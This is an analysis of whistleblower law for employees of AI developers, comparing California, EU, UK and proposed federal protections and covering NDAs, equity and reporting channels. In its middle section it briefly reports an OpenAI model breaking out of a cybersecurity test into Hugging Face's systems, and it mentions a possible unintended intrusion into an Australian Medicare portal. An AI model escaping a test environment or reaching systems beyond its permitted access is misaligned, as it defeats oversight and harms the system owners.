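The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU rules. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI developers, that since August 2026 the directive has given enforceable protection under the AI Act to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers workers in every industry. The bill in the last row protects nobody yet.

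| Law | Who may report | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Protected recipients | Proof of retaliation | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | No | Government and law-enforcement agencies; superiors; colleagues able to investigate | Contributing factor | Court orders; penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee; legal fees; other remedies |
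| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if catastrophic | State attorney general; federal authorities; superiors; covered colleagues able to investigate | Contributing factor | Court orders; legal fees |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Yes | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | Employee proves the link | Reinstatement; lost pay |
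| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes | Supervisors; public bodies | Employee proves the link | Reinstatement; lost pay |
| Connecticut General Statutes 31-51m | Employees | No | Public bodies | Employee proves the link | Reinstatement; lost pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and contractors' staff | Only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Employer; authorities; the public under certain conditions | Employer must show another reason | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
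| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including some contractors | Yes | Employer; listed regulators; others under stricter conditions | For dismissal, the report must be the main reason | Compensation without a cap; interim relief |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | Yes, if someone failed to respond appropriately | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; superiors; colleagues able to act | Contributing factor | Reinstatement; double back pay; damages |

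SB 53 covers fewer people than any other law in the table. Someone who qualifies can ask a court to keep her in her job while the case continues, and she need only show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The court must consider how her treatment might discourage colleagues, and an appeal by the company does not suspend the order. California already offered the same kind of order to employees who sue under Section 1102.5. Since lawsuits can take years, an early order may help her more than a larger award at the end.

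The law's best-known penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, covers failures to publish required documents, report incidents or follow the company's own framework, as well as false statements about risk. It does not cover retaliation. If a company punishes a covered employee, she can sue, but the company cannot be fined under that section.

SB 53's list of recipients omits California's Office of Emergency Services. An employee might reasonably send her warning there, since the office takes incident reports from companies and members of the public. If she is reporting a breach of law, Section 1102.5 still protects her because it covers reports to any government agency. If she is reporting a danger that breaks no law, she is protected only if she tells the attorney general or another listed recipient.

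### A danger that breaks no law

In LawAI's example of the biggest gap in Section 1102.5, a company's internal tests show that a user can bypass its model's safeguards with little effort and get extremely effective help making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. If the release breaks no law, the company can dismiss an employee for warning the government, and she has no claim under Section 1102.5.

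SB 53 narrows the gap in two ways. It protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It also makes some of a company's promises legally binding. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A release that departs from a large developer's framework therefore violates state law, and Section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reports it. Kodama and Chen confirm this reading in their advice to staff.

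This second route may help more people than the first, because it does not depend on an employee's job. But each company writes its own framework. If a developer promises only to "consider" a test result, its staff have little to report if it considers the result and releases the model anyway.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Writing about an early draft, LawAI gave another example of a risk left out, a model that gives excellent instructions for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. The enacted definition still excludes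 that model, even if hundreds of people could die, and it also excludes a chatbot that worsens users' delusions.

Illinois protects an employee with a good-faith belief that her employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York's standard is similar. Neither state requires a minimum number of deaths. The federal law for government employees has used the same phrase for decades, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. Their paper applies this standard to a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

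The gap is probably smaller in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores a grave danger may well be breaking EU law. The Directive does not protect warnings about danger in general, but an employee with reasonable grounds to think the developer is breaking the law could report a breach.

### Who is a "covered employee"

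California's SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. LawAI described the early draft as covering contractors too, which may explain why summaries of the law disagree. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press) that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

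The engineer who ran the dangerous-capability test almost certainly qualifies. A product engineer who reads her results in a shared folder probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor who labels data. A safety tester whose manager moved her to another team last month may or may not qualify. Since the company decides who is responsible for what, it has some control over whom the law protects, and an employee may not learn whether she qualified until she is in court.

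The gap in SB 53's coverage leaves the excluded employees unprotected only when they report dangers that break no law. Section 1102.5 protects them when they report violations, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. However, SB 53 does not give them the right to use the anonymous internal channel or to receive a notice explaining the law.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help attackers. Risk staff are better placed than most colleagues to tell a real danger from an alarming but harmless result, so protecting only them may reduce the number of weak tips the attorney general receives. Covering fewer employees also makes the required channel cheaper to run.

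These arguments mostly support limits on what people disclose and to whom. SB 53 already has those limits. It doesn't protect public disclosures or reports to competitors, and it exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The concern about weak tips is a stronger argument, but Dyck and colleagues found that employees tend to discover fraud by accident, through their ordinary work. If the same is true of AI, many witnesses will have no formal responsibility for risk. California could keep its limits and protect everyone who works or has worked for a developer, including contractors. That seems worthwhile even though the attorney general would have more reports to read.

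### The bill before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover every employer in the AI industry, and it defines AI broadly enough to reach many others. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. An insider who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and get a jury trial. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force her into private arbitration.

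AIWI, which runs the Third Opinion service, supports the bill but wants it amended. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, July 2026) sets out AIWI's objections. The most important objection is to how the bill treats dangers that break no law. The bill protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. According to Gitau and colleagues, no other federal whistleblower law uses this phrase. They argue that an insider would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

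The first point is slightly overstated. The bill protects information about conduct that an insider "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would have to prove only that she had good reason to think the company's response was inadequate, not that it was.

The phrase causes more trouble when someone reports quickly. Suppose a tester finds a dangerous capability on Monday, tells her manager that afternoon, and is dismissed on Tuesday. When she reported the danger, nobody had yet failed to respond to it, so the company's lawyers could argue that she had not reported a violation. Read literally, the bill gives the least protection to prompt internal reports, which most companies say they want. A court might avoid that result, but she could not count on it.

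Congress should remove the phrase, as AIWI recommends. The bill's sponsors may have wanted to distinguish a danger that a company is mishandling from one that it is managing well, since frontier developers routinely look for dangerous capabilities and their staff discuss them every day. But protecting a tester who mentions a well-managed danger places very little burden on the company, because it can still dismiss her for unrelated reasons.

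Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal claim unless the same facts showed a federal violation or a mishandled danger. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, and to protect people who refuse an unlawful order or help someone else to report.

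They cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The bill offers double back pay but does not mention equity, and courts have disagreed about whether unvested shares count. If a court excluded equity, an engineer on median pay would receive between $479,000 and $624,000 for a year's lost work, roughly the total pay she had lost. If it included equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. The $10,000 penalty under Section 1102.5 is about a week of her pay.

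Many people at AI developers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so they can lose the right to stay if they are dismissed. For some, that is a greater loss than the money. Gitau and colleagues propose work permission and protection from removal for up to two years at a time while a complaint is pending. This could change more decisions about reporting than a larger payment would, because money that arrives years later does not reverse a family's move abroad.

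AIWI also proposes that the law presume any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, let courts protect an insider's job during the case, and ban agreements that discourage reporting. It proposes prison terms for individuals and fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $200 million per violation, whereas the present bill includes no fines. The prison terms would probably add less, since prosecutors would have to prove that a manager acted deliberately, and AIWI expects few prosecutions.

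The bill does not protect public disclosure. AIWI would protect it when other channels have failed or are likely to fail, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU Directive has a similar rule, but it would be new in the United States. Companies could reasonably object that "likely to fail" leaves a lot to the insider's judgement.

The bill has two smaller gaps. First, it applies the contributing-factor standard to complaints at the Department of Labor but has no matching rule for lawsuits in court. Second, an insider must complain to the department before suing, and the aviation law whose procedure the bill borrows allows only 90 days for that. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), a lawyers' guide, mentions a six-year time limit, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, so an insider who relied on it could miss the 90-day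 deadline and lose her claim.

### The bill's progress, and the threat to state laws

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, and 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

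Other proposals in Congress could weaken the state laws that now protect insiders by preempting them, which means overriding them with federal law. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and that this override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the draft would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

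Senators were discussing a similar plan, which would stop states from enforcing laws on certain AI risks and require developers to show that they take reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On 29 September, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

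Federal preemption could remove protection for whistleblowers even if it left every whistleblower clause in place. Section 1102.5 would probably remain in force because it is a general employment law. But it protects reports of violations, and if Congress overrode a developer's duty to follow its own framework, departing from the framework would no longer be a violation. For the same reason, the second half of SB 53's protection would no longer cover anything.

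Federal duties could make up for this if they were as strong as the state ones. Section 1102.5 also covers federal law, so it would protect an employee who reported a breach of a new federal duty. A broad duty to take reasonable precautions would also turn many dangers that are lawful today into possible violations. The Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker than those in Grassley's bill. Insiders would be worst off if a ban on state rules passed without federal duties or federal protection.

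### An outside evaluator who sees results misreported

Suppose a tester at an independent evaluation organisation in California finds that a new model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer's published summary claims that outside testers found no such help. She wants to tell the state's attorney general.

Her evidence points to a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, so Section 1102.5 covers both the content of her report and its recipient. Courts have also applied that law to reports about another company's wrongdoing, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to Californian employment law. Her own employer therefore may not legally punish her for the report.

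The developer, though, is not her employer. It can't dismiss her, but it can refuse to let her organisation test the next model. Section 1102.5 treats some companies that use another firm's workers as employers. This might help a tester who works in the developer's offices, but probably not one whose organisation runs its own tests under a partnership.

Someone who assesses risks for a developer but works for another company could argue that SB 53 protects her. The law forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee, which it defines as "an employee" responsible for assessing certain risks, without specifying whose employee. But it also requires developers to post notices in their own workplaces and draw attention to their own reporting lines, so a court would more likely conclude that the legislature meant a developer's own staff.

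The federal bill may not help either, because it defines an employer as whoever pays the insider for the work. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and forbidding retaliation by any organisation that can influence that person's work through a contract. Both changes are necessary because the developer can punish the tester most easily by punishing her organisation.

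She would be better protected in Europe. The Directive covers people who work for contractors, and it also covers organisations connected with the person who reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in which they promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about serious risks learned through work for the company. The promise covers her only if she did work for the developer, which a company might dispute if it had not paid for the tests.

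### An executive whom OpenAI dismissed

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had committed "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies this.

The public argument was about OpenAI's motive, but under California law a court would first have to decide whether her objections were a protected disclosure. She was an employee who raised her concerns inside the company, and Section 1102.5 covers reports to superiors. It would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children online. An objection that the product was unwise or harmful would not be enough. SB 53 almost certainly would not apply,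 because harm to children from such a product would not come from a weapon, an unsupervised crime or a loss of control. The federal bill might cover a substantial danger to public health, if she had reason to think OpenAI was not responding to it properly.

If her objections qualified, the contributing-factor standard would help her considerably. A dismissal within weeks is evidence of a link, though not proof. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. A court would look at when the complaint arrived, who decided on the dismissal, whether they knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing.

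The court could accept parts of both accounts. If OpenAI received a complaint it took seriously but acted more harshly because of her objections, she could win. If her objections annoyed the people who dismissed her but didn't affect the outcome, OpenAI could win. Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but the public facts don't establish retaliation.

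### A warning to Australia's government

On 10 September 2026 OpenAI told Australia's government about a breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If an OpenAI employee in California had told the government in August, officials could have had time to close the portal and protect patients' records. Whistleblower laws are supposed to encourage this kind of early warning.

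SB 53 would not protect her, because it covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, but not to foreign governments. The exposure of Medicare records would also be unlikely to reach the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Section 1102.5 is less clear. It protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying a country, so she could argue that an Australian agency qualifies. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken American law. Breaking into a computer can be a federal crime even when the computer is abroad, but the crime depends on intent. If one of OpenAI's systems had entered the portal without anyone intending it, the company might have committed no offence. The federal bill covers "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", also without specifying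 a country, but a court would probably assume that Congress meant American agencies.

Australia's Corporations Act protects employees of companies, including some foreign ones, who report misconduct or a danger to the public. But the protection covers reports to the country's financial regulators and certain other listed bodies, and the agency that runs the portal might not be among them. An employee of a San Francisco company who reported to the right body might still have to enforce her rights against the company in an Australian court.

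Her safest course in August would have been to send the same facts to the FBI. Section 1102.5 clearly covers the FBI as a recipient, though it would have protected her only if she had reason to suspect a crime. The Australians would have had to rely on the FBI to pass on the warning.

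## Contracts, equity and trade secrets

An insider protected by law may still keep quiet because she has signed a contract that requires it. LawAI notes that employers, especially in technology, often require staff to sign broad confidentiality agreements. Some ask departing employees to make further promises, when much of their wealth may be tied up in the company.

### Four kinds of agreement

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars a person from sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. A forced arbitration clause sends disputes with the employer to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An equity clawback lets the company take back shares, or similar stakes in its value, if a person refuses to sign something or breaks a promise. Equity "vests" once the employee has worked long enough to earn it, so a clawback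 of vested equity takes away pay for work already done.

American courts usually enforce contracts that competent adults have signed, but may refuse to enforce one that would violate an important public policy. The table roughly summarizes the legal position of an employee of an American AI developer.

| Agreement | What it can usually do | What it cannot lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Stop her giving confidential information to rivals, the press or the public | Stop her reporting a securities violation to the SEC |
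| Non-disparagement agreement | Stop her criticising the company in public | Stop her reporting a securities violation to the SEC |
| Forced arbitration clause | Keep most disputes with her employer out of court | Keep a retaliation claim under Sarbanes-Oxley out of court |
| Equity clawback | Cancel unvested equity when she leaves | Punish her for a protected disclosure |

Companies rarely try to take back vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to do so "egregious and unusual".

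### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company. According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his website, the agreement even forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

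Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had left that spring without signing. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which implies that their other assets came to roughly $350,000. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

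Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him telling the *New York Times* in June that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence. This opinion reveals no technical secret, so an ordinary NDA would not forbid it, but the exit agreement would have.

OpenAI changed course within about a week of Piper's story. In an apology reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents then leaked to Vox showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. He may have signed without reading them closely, but the terms were in the company's founding paperwork.

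On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. CNBC reports that it also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses, except those that bound both sides. The release described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore covered most former staff, but not all. People with mutual clauses probably negotiated their exits, so they may include some of the most senior former staff.

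### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They made four requests of developers:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other vested benefits.
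2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

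In the same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC. Their lawyers set out four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves secret, and give up the payments Congress had created for whistleblowers.

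If the allegations are right, the consent rule may have been the most damaging, because an employee who asks permission to talk to the government reveals to her employer who she is and what worries her. The waiver of payments would have reduced R, the reward in the earlier formula, to zero.

The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that the SEC had replied to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. A year later, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) still described the case as unresolved.

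In an August letter, Senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. A low number would not show that few employees wanted to report, because those most afraid of the company would not have asked.

### What developers have changed

OpenAI has since published a policy on reporting concerns and stated that it does not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement agencies. In 2025 Wilson and colleagues objected that this statement might not be a promise not to punish such disclosures, and that it did not appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

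At other developers, the clearest changes are the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires and the promise in the EU's Code of Practice not to retaliate. The letter's most controversial request was to protect employees who publish confidential information after other processes have failed, and neither change does this.

### Legal limits on secrecy

The complaint against OpenAI relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. Gitau and colleagues explain that a contract can violate the rule even if it never stopped a particular employee from reporting. According to LawAI, the SEC often brings charges against companies whose NDAs make no exception for such reports.

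The rule is less useful for safety reports because it covers only securities violations. A developer that breaks its public safety commitments may have misled investors, in which case the rule would apply. But as Wilson and colleagues point out, employees of a company that made no commitments would have nothing to report on this basis, however dangerous its models are.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Someone who wrongfully discloses one can face a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

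This immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, and neither does Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. SB 53 narrows this gap in both laws by making large developers' published frameworks binding. The immunity also appears to cover only reports to American officials, so the OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia's government probably could not rely on it if her warning contained a trade secret. Wilson and colleagues propose extending the immunity to confidential reports of significant risks to public welfare.

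The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still before Congress, would prevent employers from using a contract to waive the rights it creates. LawAI recommends such explicit wording. Some state laws forbid any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting, wording that might not cover an NDA negotiated with one person.

### Clauses that work even when they are void

An employee who doesn't know that a clause is unenforceable may obey it anyway. In a survey of AI staff quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one respondent knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached their confidentiality agreements with the company, though a single response is not evidence of how common this belief is. In the discussion that simeon_c started, one participant had met many people who seemed constrained by their NDAs, and thought that legal uncertainty led people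 to share almost nothing about an organisation. Another, who had signed NDAs with OpenAI at least three times, considered them reasonable and was much more worried about non-disparagement agreements.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer has $2 million of vested equity, and her contract says she will lose it if she reports a danger to the government. A lawyer would put the chance of a court allowing this at 2 per cent, but she guesses 30 per cent. Her expected loss is $40,000 on the lawyer's estimate and $600,000 on hers. The $560,000 overestimate may deter her from reporting, and legal advice could correct it. If the contract also forbids her to mention that it exists, she may be afraid to show it to a lawyer.

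OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat of cancellation could still have kept former employees silent. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of the manager and the engineer, the manager does not have to carry out a threat that keeps the engineer silent.

A law that only makes a clause unenforceable gives a company little reason to delete it, because the company still benefits whenever an employee believes it. Rule 21F-17 makes it risky for a company to include the clause at all, and Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to do the same for AI. Employees who have already signed also need to be told that they are free to report. The whistleblowers' lawyers asked the SEC to make OpenAI notify all its current and former staff, and such a notice might produce more reports than a fine would.

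### Information that should stay secret

Developers have good reasons for many of their confidentiality rules. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Details of an unfixed security flaw help attackers, and a reader may learn from a test log how to get a model's help with a weapon. If staff could publish this material whenever they were alarmed, they could cause the harm they wanted to prevent. These reasons don't justify a ban on criticism that reveals nothing secret.

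A common proposal is to let insiders report in confidence to a competent authority, so that the government learns of the danger and the secret stays protected. This works well for most reports. The engineer who helped hide a dangerous test result could tell an investigator which test she ran, what the company published and where it keeps the logs. She would not need to copy the model's weights, and the investigator could demand the logs through a secure process.

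Wilson and colleagues argue that the finding of a safety test may not be a trade secret. They also cite American rules on highly hazardous chemicals, under which trade secrets must be made available for accident investigations and compliance audits, but employers can ask for confidentiality agreements.

Researchers have found few cases in which whistleblowers harmed a company by revealing trade secrets. In those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood-testing technology did not work. This record is only partly reassuring, because fear of lawsuits may have prevented other disclosures. Leaked model weights could also do far more damage than most leaked business secrets.

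The proposal depends heavily on the authority that receives the reports. An agency that holds files on dangerous capabilities is a target for thieves, so it needs strong security as well as staff who understand the files. If it ignores a report, confidentiality hides that failure from everyone else. Sometimes the public also needs to be warned directly. For example, customers whose data a product is exposing can protect themselves only if someone tells them.

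The letter's signatories would allow publication once other processes had failed. Developers can reasonably object that an anxious employee might decide too soon that they had failed, or publish too much. A law could partly address this objection by setting a deadline for the authority to respond. After the deadline, an employee could publish that the danger exists and that the authority has not responded, but not model weights, working attack methods or weapons instructions. Even a short description can help an attacker, so the authority should be able to ask a court for more time.

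### Unvested equity and visas

A company can pressure staff without any unlawful clause, because employees who lose their jobs usually also lose their unvested equity. Until recently, new staff at OpenAI also had to wait before any of their equity vested. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reports that the company cut this wait from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the wait altogether. xAI reportedly made a similar change. OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity, but competition for staff seems to have been the main cause.

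Suppose an engineer receives equity worth $1.2 million that vests monthly over four years, and the company dismisses her after 11 months. She would keep $275,000 and lose the other $925,000. If she had to stay 12 months before any of the equity vested, she would lose all of it.

Courts might not restore that money even if the dismissal was illegal retaliation. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. OpenAI has paid some staff in profit participation units instead of traditional equity, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to state explicitly that back pay includes equity, and suggest that early vesting could be a strong incentive to report.

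Compensation that excludes equity would hardly deter a large developer from dismissing a whistleblower. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to Nusca. At that rate, a $600,000 payment to a dismissed whistleblower would equal less than an hour of spending on stock-based pay.

An employee on an H-1B or similar visa sponsored by the company can also lose years of progress towards permanent residence if they lose the job. The employer can create this pressure without dismissing anyone, for instance by delaying renewal paperwork, and such a delay is easy to mistake for an administrative problem. The federal bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner" might cover such delays, but the bill does not mention immigration status.

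Gitau and colleagues would define withdrawing or not renewing visa sponsorship as retaliation when a report prompted it. In California, a court order that keeps an employee in her job during a lawsuit could already help preserve her visa. But she would have to get the order before her permission to stay ran out, and she could not be sure of getting it in time when deciding whether to report.

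## Whether to report to the employer or to the regulator first

Most insiders who report a problem tell someone at work first. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) traced what happened next in 868 cases from the advice line of Public Concern at Work, a British charity. The charity's advisers had noted whom each caller told, in what order, and how managers responded.

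| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside it | Trade union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

About half of the callers first raised their concern with their line manager. On the second attempt, a third went to someone more senior. Half of the fourth attempts went outside the employer, but that is only 11 people.

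These reporting paths are probably longer than usual, because people whose first report solved the problem had little reason to ring an advice line. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite research on Australian public servants in which 97 per cent of reporting began inside the organisation and 90 per cent stayed there. Even people who could expect money for going to the government often start with their employer. According to data from the SEC's whistleblower programme, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. Only half of the first reports were internal in Beri and Baker's 30 cases, but these were famous cases, a sample that leaves out most problems that companies fix quietly.

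Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers for a study published in 1999 and found that many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told their line manager and then senior management, each time expecting someone to fix the problem. Attempts to discredit or punish them often turned them into determined opponents. An employee who mentions a worrying test result to her manager may not realise that she has made a report or chosen a channel. A law that protects only people who report to the right recipient first will leave some of these employees unprotected.

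### The case for telling the employer first

An employer can often act faster than a regulator. A head of safety can postpone a model's release in an afternoon, while a regulator has to read the report, request documents and perhaps go to court. But that speed helps only if the report reaches someone with the authority and the will to act. In 72 per cent of the British cases, the suspected wrongdoer was senior to the caller. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also cite a 1998 study by Dworkin and Baucus of 33 legal cases involving dismissed whistleblowers. Those who had reported internally were usually ineffective, partly because most had complained to managers involved in the wrongdoing.

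The employer also knows context that an insider may lack. An engineer who finds a result missing from a risk assessment may not know that a colleague discovered a fault in the test and repeated it. Someone at the company could show her the new result in ten minutes, and no innocent person would face an investigation. But a manager who knows the context can also invent a convincing excuse, so the engineer needs to see the new result for herself.

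Finally, companies can learn from reports. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from a provider of reporting systems. They point out elsewhere that directors rarely see information that the chief executive's staff have not selected, and employees' reports are an exception.

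The two accounting scholars measured how actively each company used its system, partly by counting reports, and compared this with the company's later legal troubles. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use (standard deviation measures how widely companies vary).

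| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Companies with busier internal systems did not have more whistleblower reports to regulators.

It is hard to tell whether the internal reports caused the fall in lawsuits. Companies with more wrongdoing should have more reports and more lawsuits, so differences in wrongdoing would tend to hide a benefit of reporting rather than create a false one. Good management is harder to rule out as an explanation. Companies with weaker governance or more signs of manipulated earnings used their reporting systems less. In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), which sells such systems, Stubben and Welch add that many executive teams had a goal of zero reports, which is easy to reach if employees don't know the system exists. Such executives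 may well attract more lawsuits for other reasons.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that hears early about a dangerous product can use the time to prepare its defence as well as to repair the product. The study gives boards a good reason to welcome internal reports and to be suspicious when there are none. It doesn't compare people who told their employer first with people who went straight to a regulator, so it doesn't show which order is better.

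### The case for going straight to the regulator

The person who receives an internal report usually works for the company. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which advises that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially if the legal department handles the reports. Company lawyers have to act in the company's interest, and they are not required to pass a complaint to the government. The company may also claim that its lawyers' discussions of the report are privileged, which could make retaliation harder to prove.

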